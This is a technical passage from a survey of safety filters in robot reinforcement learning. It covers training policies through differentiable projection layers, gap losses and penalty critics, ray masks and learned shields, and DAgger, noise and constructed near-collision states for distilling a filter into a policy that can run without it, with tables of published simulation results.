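The methods so far use the filter's output without accounting for how it depends on the proposed action. For a projection, that dependence has an exact formula, so a designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy network and train through it by gradient descent. The critic then evaluates only corrected actions, so the flat region of its graph no longer matters, but the information is instead lost in the layer's derivative.

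### From optimisation problem to network layer

On the forward pass, the network proposes an action $u$ and the layer solves

$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\lVert z-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot z\ge b .$$

On the backward pass, training needs to know how $u^{\text{safe}}$ moves when $u$ moves. Recording every step of an iterative solver and differentiating each one would work but takes a lot of memory. The usual method ignores the solver's steps and differentiates the conditions that the solution satisfies. When the constraint is active, meaning that the filter has to correct the proposal, there are two:

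$$u^{\text{safe}}-u-\lambda a=0,\qquad a\cdot u^{\text{safe}}=b .$$

The first means that the correction points along $a$, with a size set by the multiplier $\lambda$. The second puts the corrected action on the boundary. Both must still hold after a small change $du$ in the proposal, so

$$du^{\text{safe}}-du-a\,d\lambda=0,\qquad a\cdot du^{\text{safe}}=0 .$$

These equations are linear in the two unknown changes. Multiplying the first by $a$ and using the second gives $d\lambda=-(a\cdot du)/\lVert a\rVert^2$, and therefore

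$$du^{\text{safe}}=P\,du,\qquad P=I-\frac{a\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

$P$ is the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix of its derivatives. When the proposal is already safe, the layer changes nothing and its Jacobian is the identity. Software such as cvxpylayers builds and solves the same kind of linear system for problems with many constraints. The update for a deterministic policy becomes

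$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\;P\;\nabla q(x,u^{\text{safe}})\big],$$

with the critic's gradient taken at the corrected action.

### The gradient towards the obstacle

For the agent beside the flat obstacle, $a=(-1,0)$, so

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network proposes (1.0, 0.5) m/s and the layer outputs (0.3, 0.5) m/s. Suppose that at this output the critic's estimate rises by 2 per m/s of rightward speed and by 0.4 per m/s of upward speed. Multiplying the gradient (2, 0.4) by $P$ gives (0, 0.4), so the policy learns to steer upwards, but its proposed rightward speed stays at 1.0 m/s.

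This is action aliasing again, but the critic's errors can no longer help, because the layer multiplies the critic's slope by zero. The size of the gap makes no difference either, because $P$ depends only on the direction of the constraint. Adding slack to the filter barely helps, since only about one ten-thousandth of the gradient gets through with the slack penalty of $10^4$ that Gadipudi and colleagues used.

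### Corners

With several active constraints, the vectors $a$ become the rows of a matrix $A$, and the Jacobian is

$$P=I-A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A .$$

$P$ removes every direction that would change any active constraint. If a second obstacle sits above the agent at the same distance, the active constraint rows are (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and $P$ is zero, so no gradient passes for any proposal that breaks both limits.

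Training can drive a policy into such a corner. Suppose the goal lies up and to the right and the proposal is (1.0, 0.25). The gradient keeps raising the upward speed until one update takes it to, say, 0.32. Both constraints are now active, and the proposal stays at (1.0, 0.32) unless learning in other states shifts it. When Markgraf and colleagues trained a policy for one fixed state of an obstacle-avoidance task, it moved along the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a corner.

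Three robots in a plane have six velocity components between them. If all three pairs are at their closing-speed limits and the robots are not in a line, the gradient passes through the layer in only three directions. These are the velocity changes that leave every closing speed the same, which means shifting the whole team along either axis or rotating it as a rigid body. The gradient therefore cannot train one robot to slow down for another.

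### Layers from 2017 to 2022

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) added a quadratic-program layer to a policy for a robot arm that had to reach around obstacles, in simulation and on hardware. They were motivated by the difficulty of choosing a collision penalty. With a penalty of 20 points, a simulated arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With 1,000 points, it collided less often but stayed near its starting pose and ignored its targets. The layer kept every executed action within the constraints. They penalised unsafe proposals during training. The layer was fully differentiable, but they presented end-to-end training through it as a future use.

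In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) avoided using a solver by assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time. They first learned, from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, how each action changes quantities such as the distance to a wall. The layer then applies the single-constraint projection formula, which takes three lines of code. If a proposed action violates several constraints, the layer corrects only the one with the largest multiplier. At the corner above, a proposal of (1.0, 0.8) would become (0.3, 0.8), which still breaks the second limit by 0.5 m/s. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their simulated tasks.

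In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) built the layer with cvxpylayers and added a gap loss. In their small example, the gradients lead to the best permitted action when the layer is included, and otherwise to the action that would be best if there were no constraints.

A layer can also have trainable constraints. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes the barrier condition depend on the robot's surroundings, to reduce needless caution while keeping the guarantee, and trains it together with the network. The paper tests this on merging traffic and on robot navigation in two and three dimensions. In the running example, the corrected rightward speed is $\alpha h$, so its derivative with respect to the gain $\alpha$ is $h=0.1$. The gain can therefore receive a gradient even when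 the proposal cannot. This suits a layer that stays in place, but it is a drawback for distillation, because the layer that the engineer plans to remove then stores some of what the system learns.

Training through the layer seems to improve the combined controller. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that two such designs performed better in simulation than a controller with a separately added barrier filter. In all these designs, the layer is a permanent part of the controller.

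### What removing the layer requires

The training objective depends on the network only through the corrected action, so training does not favour a safe proposal over an unsafe one that the layer corrects to the same action. The layer keeps the combined system safe, but the network on its own can remain as unsafe as it was before training.

Deploying the policy without the filter therefore requires another loss term that depends on the proposal. The simplest is the gap loss, whose gradient points along the correction. The task gradient that passes through the layer is perpendicular to the correction, so for a flat boundary neither gradient offsets the other. With a weight of 1 on the squared gap, the update lowers the rightward speed in proportion to 1.4 and raises the upward speed in proportion to 0.4. Any positive weight eventually brings the proposal back to the boundary. Adding a gap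 loss to imitation of an unsafe expert lacks this advantage, because the policy settles outside the safe set.

Just inside the boundary of the safe set, the gap loss is zero and the layer passes the full task gradient of 2. With a step size of 0.01, a proposal of 0.295 m/s jumps to 0.315 and then drifts back down towards the 0.3 limit. The network's proposals are therefore slightly over the limit most of the time, which is another reason to compute the gap to a slightly stricter set.

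Training with an extra term does not guarantee that a policy will be independent of the layer. Findeisen and colleagues trained drones with such a term, and the drones still did worse without their filter.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues made the most thorough comparison between treating the filter as part of the environment and training through it as part of the policy. They prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value function, so the best policy achieves the same return in either. The training process differs between the two, except for one class of algorithms, where it is the same.

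The class consists of algorithms that sample actions at random and use a critic that values states rather than actions. Filtering a random policy creates a technical problem. If the mean speed is 0.3 m/s, half the draws are above the limit and all of them end up at exactly 0.3, so the corrected action has no ordinary probability density there. An unbiased update avoids this by using the probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the corrected one:

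$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\big].$$

The advantage estimate $\hat A$ comes from the rewards and the state values along the robot's path, which are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Both treatments therefore produce identical updates throughout training if they start from the same weights. The filter's Jacobian never appears in these updates, so the designer can leave the filter in the environment. The proof covers algorithms that follow the basic policy gradient, such as A2C. Markgraf and colleagues left out proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, which modify that gradient.

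The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which do need the Jacobian. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic is trained only on corrected actions, so computing its training target also requires projecting the next action.

### The penalty critic

A reward penalty can't repair a policy trained through the layer, because the penalty would enter through the same critic and lose the same component on the way back. The gap loss avoids the layer but ignores future corrections. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future squared gaps from the proposed action. They train it towards the target

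$$y=w\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,q_{\text{pen}}(x',u'),$$

where $u'$ is the next proposed action. The policy update then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\,P\,\nabla q(x,u^{\text{safe}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big].$$

Of the two critics, only the task critic has its gradient passed through the layer. With $w=1$, the immediate penalty alone gives $q_{\text{pen}}$ a slope of 1.4 at a proposal of 1.0 m/s, so the rightward speed falls. The penalty critic also has a slope inside the safe set wherever a safe action would lead to later corrections. In single-state tests, the gap loss brought the policy to the edge of the safe set, while the penalty critic brought it inside.

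### Returns and corrections on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested all the variants on their quadrotor, building energy, pendulum and navigation tasks. They used TD3, which trains deterministic policies, and A2C. For each setting, they trained seven policies and tested each on ten random seeds. The table gives the average return for TD3, with the number of corrections per episode in brackets. For methods with a weight, it shows the weight that gave the highest return.

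| Training | Quadrotor | Building energy | Pendulum | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −49 (194) | −16 (17) | −12 (0) | −34 (84) |
| The same with reward penalty | −43 (46) | −19 (3) | −13 (0) | −33 (80) |
| Filter in policy | −66 (200) | −26 (23) | −11 (4) | −51 (82) |
| The same with gap loss | −49 (193) | −14 (16) | −8 (1) | −26 (44) |
| The same with penalty critic | −44 (135) | −13 (12) | −7 (17) | −31 (43) |

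Without a remedy, training through the filter gave clearly worse returns on three of the four tasks, and some runs never converged. This fits the theory that a zero in the Jacobian is harder to escape than a flat critic. Both remedies raised the return on every task, and at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty in a statistical comparison. Choosing the best of four weights on the test results inflates the results of every method that has a weight, but this affects both arrangements.

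The better remedy depended on whether the best action lay well inside the safe set or on its boundary. The penalty critic had the higher return on the quadrotor, pendulum and building tasks, where good actions often lie well inside the set. The gap loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action tends to be on the boundary.

With A2C, the two arrangements gave identical results, as the proof predicts. A reward penalty improved the return from −177 to −25 on the pendulum and from −66 to −50 on the quadrotor. A gap loss on the policy's mean did better than the penalty on the pendulum, at −7, but worse on the quadrotor. In navigation, A2C scored −19 without any remedy, and every remedy lowered the return. The paper lists the same gap-loss figures for the building task under both algorithms. One set is probably a copying error, so the table's gap-loss entry for that task may be wrong.

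For filter-free deployment, the correction counts in brackets matter more than the returns, and they rank the methods differently. On the quadrotor, the gap loss raised the return by 17 points, but the filter still corrected nearly every step. The penalty critic came within two points of the reward penalty's return but needed almost three times as many corrections. In navigation, however, both remedies earned higher returns than the reward penalty with roughly half the corrections. They still needed more than 40 corrections per episode, which is far too many for a robot that will run without the filter.

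The filter was on in all these tests, and counting its corrections is only a partial substitute for testing without it. The count doesn't measure the size of each correction, and after one uncorrected action the robot may reach states that the filter had always kept it out of. A count of zero is more informative, since an episode in which the filter never acts would run identically without it. With TD3, the reward penalty brought the average count to zero on the building task, but training through the filter never did so on any task.

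Training through the filter also took longer than training with the filter in the environment, by a factor of about 3.6 for navigation, 6 for the pendulum and 9 to 12.5 for the quadrotor and building tasks. A reward penalty added no measurable time. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra time to differentiating through cvxpylayers, and it grew with the complexity of the projection. A barrier filter with one constraint needs only the formula for $P$, so it should add far less time. An engineer who wants to remove the filter has stronger reasons than computing time to prefer the reward penalty. It is simpler, and on three of the four tasks it left the deterministic policy less dependent on the filter.

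### Scaling actions instead of projecting them

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had a stronger reason to differentiate the filter. They trained policies in a differentiable simulator, so the gradient of the reward runs back through the simulated motion to the action. A projection in that path blocks part of the gradient, or all of it if the action has a single component. Two of their ten pendulum runs with a plain projection got stuck, compared with one of ten without a filter.

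Their alternative, the ray mask, scales actions towards the centre of the safe set instead of projecting them. Let $c$ be the centre and $d$ the direction from $c$ to the proposal. Along that direction, $\ell$ is the distance to the proposal, $\ell_s$ the distance to the edge of the safe set, and $\ell_f$ the distance to the edge of what the motors can do. The linear version returns

$$u^{\text{safe}}=c+\frac{\ell}{\ell_f}\,\ell_s\,d .$$

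The space of possible actions shrinks to fit inside the safe set, and different proposals always produce different outputs. The Jacobian has full rank almost everywhere. A second version replaces $\ell/\ell_f$ with $\tanh(\ell/\ell_s)/\tanh(\ell_f/\ell_s)$, which changes safe proposals less and maps unsafe ones close to the boundary.

In the running example, we consider only the rightward speed and assume the motors allow −2 to 2 m/s. The safe range is −2 to 0.3 m/s, with its centre at −0.85 m/s.

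| Proposed speed (m/s) | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Slope at 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The ray mask lets the gradient through, but unlike a usual safety filter, it also changes safe proposals, which makes it a poor choice for distillation. To move at 0.3 m/s, the policy has to propose 2 m/s. The better it learns the task, the closer its proposals come to full speed towards the obstacle, which is safe only with the mask on. A gap loss doesn't solve this, because in this direction the gap is zero only at the centre of the safe set. The masked controller could still serve as a teacher, since its outputs are safe and a second network could learn to imitate them directly.

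The mask gave mixed results as a permanent safeguard. The return on the quadrotor, using the training algorithm that relies on the simulator's gradients, was −157 without a filter, −333 with the projection and −251 with the linear mask. Adding a gap loss raised the projection's return to the level of unfiltered training. The hyperbolic mask with a gap loss did best of the filtered variants on the quadrotor, and none of its runs got stuck on any task. Walter and colleagues exclude stuck runs from the average returns, which favours the variants that got stuck more often.

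Walter and colleagues also tried replacing the mask's Jacobian with the identity on the backward pass. This restores the full gradient and gives the right direction if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, the policy converges to the wrong point on the boundary, and one or two of ten runs got stuck on each task. Training with the projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without a filter. Training with the mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long because it requires finding the centre of the safe set first. They did not test any policy with its safeguard removed.

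### An anticipation loss through a learned shield

For a walking robot, no one can write down the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Ju and colleagues trained five networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over the next fraction of a second, and combined them into a cautious estimate. Their filter, which they call a shield, takes the gradient of this estimate with respect to the action as the constraint direction $a$. It then applies the one-constraint formula with some slack:

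$$u^{\text{safe}}=u+\frac{\max(b-a\cdot u,\,0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\kappa}\;a .$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree, and $\kappa=1000$ is the slack penalty. When they disagree more, the shield corrects less.

The researchers compared two ways to compute $a$. The first differentiates through the simulator's model of the next state, but strong pushes made that model unreliable. In one illustrated run, its safety estimate fell to about 0.5 while the value at the actual next state stayed near 1, and the shield made unnecessary corrections. The second needs no model because the networks take the action as an input. It performed better than the first under pushes but worse under frequent noise in the actions.

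The anticipation loss is the squared distance between the policy's mean action $\mu_\theta(x)$ and the shield's output for a sampled action:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ant}}=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\mu_\theta(x)-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\big].$$

Regression onto a policy's own filtered actions makes the policy slow down a little more with each round of training. Passing the gradient through a differentiable shield can prevent this. Suppose the speed limit is 0.3 m/s, the sampled speed is the mean plus random noise, and the code differentiates through that sum. If a draw is below the limit, the shield leaves it alone, so the difference between the mean and the output is just the noise. Changing the mean doesn't alter that difference, so the gradient is zero. If a draw is above the limit, the output is 0.3 whatever the mean, and the gradient pulls the mean toward 0.3. The mean therefore settles at the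 limit instead of creeping below it, although this leaves no room for error.

In simulation, the full method kept the robot walking more often than ordinary training or a learned barrier filter, on flat and uneven ground, under pushes and noisy actions. A prediction horizon of half a second worked best, because a single step gave too little warning and a full second made the shield too conservative.

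These results support the shield more than the anticipation loss. Ju and colleagues gave the loss a weight of only 0.01 and did not train a policy without it, so its contribution is unknown. They also kept the shield on during testing. The noisy-action test used noise to imitate a poor policy, so it measured how well the shield corrects bad actions, not how well the policy would act alone. Testing the existing policies with the shield off would measure their performance without it and require no new training.

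## Choosing the states in which to query the filter

Imitation, gap penalties and gradients through the filter improve the policy only in the states used for training, and runs with a working filter include almost no near-collision states.

### Where the filtered and unfiltered paths part

The residual is the amount by which the policy's own action breaks the filter's constraint:

$$\nu(x)=\max\{b(x)-a(x)\cdot\pi(x),\;0\}.$$

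If the agent beside the obstacle moves right at 0.5 m/s where the limit is 0.3 m/s, the residual is 0.2 m/s. For agents that control their velocity, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the residual is zero for every constraint at every step of the filtered path, the unfiltered path from the same start is identical. The filter doesn't change an action that meets every constraint, so the agent reaches the same next state with or without it, and the same holds at every later step. The two paths can therefore diverge only in a state with a positive residual.

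The first such state lies on the filtered path, so filtered data can cover it. Better imitation makes the first error rarer, but an error that is rare at each step can still be likely over a whole approach. If 1% of steps near an obstacle have a positive residual, independently of one another, a 50-step approach has a 39% chance of containing at least one such step. After the first error, the robot may enter states that no filtered run visited.

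A single step at 0.5 m/s does little harm, because it leaves the agent at $h = 0.075$ m instead of 0.085 m, and the filtered agent passes through that state too. If the error persists, the agent crosses $h = 0$. At $h = -0.02$ m the filter would make the agent back away at 0.06 m/s, but the filtered log contains no examples of forced retreat from an obstacle.

Agents that control their acceleration leave the data sooner, because an unfamiliar speed alone is enough to take them outside it. With gains of 2 and 4 per second, filtered agents rarely approach faster than $2h$, and at that speed the constraint requires braking of $4h$. At $h = 0.3$ m, the log therefore contains speeds up to about 0.6 m/s and required braking up to about 1.2 m/s². If the policy should start braking at $h = 0.5$ m and a speed of 1 m/s but starts 0.2 seconds late, it reaches $h = 0.3$ m still moving at 1 m/s, where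 the filter would require braking of 3.6 m/s².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors compound. An imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states its expert visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps, because after the first mistake every later state may be unfamiliar. For $\epsilon = 0.0005$ and 200 steps, that is up to 20 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains that in some continuous control problems the worst-case error grows exponentially in $T$, even though the expert itself recovers from disturbances.

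A training log can contain near-collision states if the filter worked badly at some point during training. For example, the learned filter of Zhang, Singh and colleagues barely changes the policy's actions at first, so early failures enter the log. If a filter works from the first step, the log contains no failures.

### Labelling the states an unfiltered policy visits

The most direct remedy is to run the policy, mistakes included, and label the states it reaches. This is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper and Cao and Borrelli used for their racing car. In the first round, the expert controls the system and the policy is trained on its actions. In each later round, the policy controls the system while the expert labels every state without acting, and the policy is then retrained on all the data collected so far. With a safety filter as the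 expert, the designer runs the policy unfiltered and logs what the filter would have returned, which requires one filter call per step.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Training on more laps driven by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a learner trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

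The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a robot that learns this way on hardware has real collisions, mostly in the early rounds.

SafeDAgger reduces this risk. As *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes it, the learner acts only while a classifier predicts that its action will stay close to the expert's. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024) adds that only the states in which the expert took over enter the training data. But if the expert is a filter that takes over at the smallest violation, SafeDAgger becomes ordinary filtered training, and the data still lacks the states that filtered training misses.

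A looser threshold would recover some of them. If the filter takes over only when the gap exceeds 0.2 m/s, an agent with a gain of 3 can approach the obstacle at up to $3h + 0.2$ m/s. This limit falls to zero at $h = -0.067$ m, just inside the 0.075 m margin, so the agent would visit states on both sides of $h = 0$ without touching the obstacle. This is an untested calculation for one velocity-controlled agent, and it leaves less than a centimetre for sensor error.

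Collisions in simulation do no damage, so the designer can label both filtered and unfiltered runs. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both to train a second filter that takes only camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action as input. The teacher was a barrier filter with access to the simulator's exact positions. For each of three scenes and three navigation policies, the team ran 800 episodes in which they recorded the teacher's correction without executing it and 800 in which the robot executed it.

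On average, 86.1% of test runs with the student filter had no collisions, compared with 91.5% with the teacher and 53.0% with no filter. Yoo and colleagues did not train a student on filtered runs alone, so the contribution of the unfiltered runs is unknown. They found that varying both the states and the proposed actions worked best. Pooling the data from all three policies and relabelling each state with other proposed actions raised the collision-free rate from 83.6% to 86.1%. Pooling alone raised it by 0.3 points, and relabelling alone lowered it by 2 points.

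### Adding noise to actions or stored states

*DART* (2017) keeps the expert, rather than the learner, in control during data collection and adds noise to the expert's actions, so the demonstrations include recoveries from small errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough to keep the error from growing exponentially if the expert recovers from disturbances. In their simulations, such noise matched the iterative methods on a running robot. It was more reliable than DAgger on a humanoid, where DAgger's poorly trained early policies collected poor data.

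With a safety filter, the noise must be added after the filter, because the filter would remove any noise that breaks its constraints. The noise can therefore make the agent break them. For an agent that keeps pressing towards the obstacle, with a gain of 3 and steps of 0.05 seconds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s makes $h$ vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.9 cm. The agent then visits both sides of the boundary and almost never goes past its 7.5 cm margin. Doubling the noise to 0.4 m/s puts the agent past the margin in about 2% of steps.

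Perturbing stored states avoids the risk because the system does not move. The designer shifts a logged state slightly and computes a label for the shifted copy. Fresh labels from a human expert take a lot of work, and methods such as the one in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) instead generate new observation-action pairs from the demonstrations. A filter is a program, so it can compute a fresh label in a fraction of a millisecond.

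The size of the shift matters a great deal. In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, Tagliabue and How (2023) trained a drone policy to copy a predictive controller that allows for wind up to a known maximum. Within that limit, the controller keeps the drone inside a tube, a region around the planned path. A simple formula gives the right action anywhere in the tube. At each time step, they sampled 16 extra states from the tube's surface and used the formula to label them with actions.

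The simulated drone then flew a figure of eight in wind that pushed it with a force of 25 to 30% of the drone's weight. A flight succeeded if the drone stayed within its state limits. The last column gives the number of demonstrations after which average success first reached 100%.

| Training data | Success in wind | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs only | 0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
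| Expert runs with random wind | 98.7% | 15 |
| Expert runs, shifts over 5% of the tube | 53.5% | not reached |
| Expert runs, shifts over the whole tube | 99.9% | 1 |

DAgger violated the limits while collecting its data, but the expert runs did not. Sampling states only slightly off the path left almost half the flights unsafe, and shifts as large as the expected disturbance fixed this after one demonstration. Tagliabue and How could choose shifts of that size because they knew the size of the disturbance in advance. A barrier filter doesn't provide a tube of expected states around the path, so its designer has to guess how far the unfiltered policy will stray.

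A shift that is too large also wastes labels. If the designer applies random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 m to an agent at $h = 0.1$ m, about 28% of the copies overlap the obstacle, where a real robot could not be. Most stored states are metres from any obstacle, so shifts of 0.3 m turn few of them into near-collisions.

### Constructing near-collision states

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore construct most of the dangerous states directly. They place simulated agents close to an obstacle, a wall or each other, compute the filter's output there, and train the policy on that output. No agent executes an action from these states, so training remains free of collisions. They call the method off-support safety-filter distillation because it queries the filter outside the range (the support) of the logged data.

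At each update they draw 256 joint states of the whole team from a mixture of three kinds:

- Synthetic boundary states make up 40%. Each keeps the obstacles and goals of a stored state but moves the agents to within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another agent, heading towards it. Agents that control their acceleration also get a random speed between 0 and 2 m/s.
- Stored states make up 30%, unchanged.
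- Perturbed stored states make up the other 30%. The code shifts positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and, for acceleration-controlled agents, velocities with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s.

The filter labels each state by correcting the action of the reference controller with the clockwise detour, which steers in the direction

$$w=\hat g+\sum_k \max(1-\Delta_k,0)\,\max(-\hat g\cdot n_k,0)\;t(n_k).$$

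Here $\hat g$ points to the goal, $\Delta_k$ is the clearance in metres from obstacle or neighbour $k$, $n_k$ points from $k$ to the agent, and $t(n_k)$ is the clockwise direction around $k$. The sum is zero in open space and grows as something blocks the way. Suppose a velocity-controlled agent is 0.2 m from an obstacle directly between it and its goal. Then $w = (1, 0.8)$, and at the top speed of 2 m/s the proposal is (1.56, 1.25) m/s. With the margin of 0.075 m, $h$ is 0.125 m and the limit on approach speed is 0.375 m/s, so the label is (0.375, 1.25) m/s, which slows the agent's approach and takes it around the obstacle.

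The distillation loss is the squared distance to these labels $y_i$, averaged over the set $\mathcal A$ of agents that have not yet reached their goals:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_q}\Big[\frac1{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\Big\lVert\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)-y_i(x)}{u_{\max}}\Big\rVert^2\Big].$$

$\mathcal D_q$ is the query distribution, here the mixture of the three kinds of state. The filter uses the positions of the whole team, but the policy receives only the observation $o_i$ that agent $i$ would have in that state. The full objective for the policy is

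$$\mathcal L=\beta_d\,\mathcal L_\pi+w_d\,(\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{half}})+\text{an entropy term},$$

with $\beta_d = 10$ and $w_d = 50$ by default. $\mathcal L_\pi$ is the advantage-weighted regression onto logged actions, with values from implicit Q-learning. $\mathcal L_{\text{half}}$ penalises the part of each agent's action that breaks its own constraints, including its half of each constraint between two robots. The entropy term keeps the sampled actions varied enough for exploration. No gradient passes through the filter.

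The policy can receive two different targets in a stored state: the action the robot executed and the filter's correction of the reference action. Both obey the limits for obstacles and walls wherever an agent can satisfy those limits, so any action between the two also obeys them. The weights determine how much the policy follows the reward rather than the reference controller.

With two updates per environment step, the method makes 512 filter calls per step, which take about 0.2 seconds at 0.4 ms each. Filtering the critic's next actions would need 16 times as many calls. The designer must also compute what the robot would observe in states that never occurred. This takes only simple arithmetic when the observations are positions and distances, but a camera-based policy would need a renderer.

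Some constructed states have no good label because no action can prevent a collision. If the distances were spread evenly up to 0.6 m, nearly a fifth of the acceleration-controlled agents heading straight for an obstacle would hit it even with full braking. A more basic risk is that the designer overlooks a kind of danger, such as two neighbours closing in from opposite sides at once. DAgger would include that state as soon as the policy reached it. Gadipudi and colleagues already ran 50 unfiltered episodes in simulation every 10,000 steps to track progress. Those runs contain the states DAgger would label, so a designer who trains in simulation could add those states to the mixture at no extra risk.

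### Unfiltered results in simulation

The agents are discs of radius 0.15 m in a square arena 10 m wide. They start on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so they all cross in the middle, where the obstacles are. For each setting, Gadipudi and colleagues trained three policies and tested each in 100 episodes without the filter. Policies with local sensing observe only what lies within 2.5 or 3 m. The baseline is their multi-agent version of CBF-RL, the reward-penalty method of Yang and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, then the percentage of agents that reached their goals.

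| Control, agents / obstacles | Distilled, local | Distilled, full view | CBF-RL, local | CBF-RL, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, 1 / 4 | 0, 100 | 0.3, 99.3 | 0, 99.3 | 0.3, 99.3 |
| Velocity, 3 / 2 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 5.7, 37.7 | 3.3, 94.3 |
| Velocity, 3 / 4 | 0, 95.4 | 7.3, 99.7 | 4.7, 0 | 20.7, 0.2 |
| Acceleration, 1 / 4 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 2.7, 99.0 | 4.0, 97.3 |
| Acceleration, 3 / 2 | 0, 100 | 0.3, 100 | 22.7, 99.3 | 23.7, 100 |
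| Acceleration, 3 / 4 | 0, 93.4 | 8.3, 98.9 | 44.0, 11.4 | 67.3, 12.4 |

The distilled policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Each setting had 300 of those episodes, so the true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1%.

With a full view of the scene, the distilled policies collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, always with obstacles. They cut inside the margin where two obstacles left a narrow gap, while the local policies waited and sometimes never reached the goal. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two kinds of policy also used different networks. The local policy's network receives the barrier value and direction of each nearby object and combines them by attention, which handles any number of objects. The full-view policy's network receives a fixed list of offsets. When they gave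 the attention network unlimited range in a separate test with acceleration control, it too had no collisions in the hardest setting. The network and its inputs therefore seem to matter more than the sensing range. Collisions also increased with more obstacles, and one full-view policy trained with eight obstacles collided in 98% of episodes.

With four obstacles and three agents, the CBF-RL baseline reached only 0 to 13% of its goals even with the filter on, so its results there are weak evidence about the effect of removing a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the barrier penalty, since every route through a crowded crossing comes close to some constraint. However, the penalty is zero for permitted actions, so exploration probably contributes too. Random actions proposed near a constraint often violate it, and a policy can avoid the penalty by staying away.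 Gadipudi and colleagues also tried three values for the penalty's weight, with one training run each, and kept the one with the fewest collisions, which favours overly cautious policies. The fairest comparison is with three acceleration-controlled agents and two obstacles. Both methods reached nearly all their goals, but CBF-RL collided in about 23% of episodes and the distilled policies in at most 0.3%.

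### What the extra labels contribute

Gadipudi and colleagues removed one component at a time in the hardest setting, which combines acceleration control and local sensing. They also tested each policy, without retraining, with sixteen agents and two obstacles. Each cell again shows collisions, then goals reached.

| Training | 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 16 agents, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3, 100 | 100, 99.7 |
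| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0, 99.9 | 100, 99.9 |
| Soft actor-critic and labels | 0, 95.4 | 13.0, 99.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning and labels | 0, 93.4 | 7.0, 99.6 |
| Labels only | 0, 93.2 | 2.0, 92.6 |

The labels removed every collision in the training scenes, regardless of the learning algorithm. Without them, even implicit Q-learning had a collision in every sixteen-agent episode. Crowds of that size produce many near-collisions that the three-agent log does not contain.

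With the labels, implicit Q-learning had about half as many collisions as soft actor-critic in the larger team. That difference may be noise, because the collision rate varied between 7.0% and 15.7% with no consistent trend as the sensing radius changed from 1.5 m to unlimited, and the default radius happened to give the lowest value.

The comparison does not show that the new states alone made the policies safe, because removing the labels also removed the reference controller's guidance and the penalty for broken constraints. Training a policy with that guidance and penalty, but only on stored states, would separate the causes. Gadipudi and colleagues did not do this, nor did they vary the 40/30/30 mixture.

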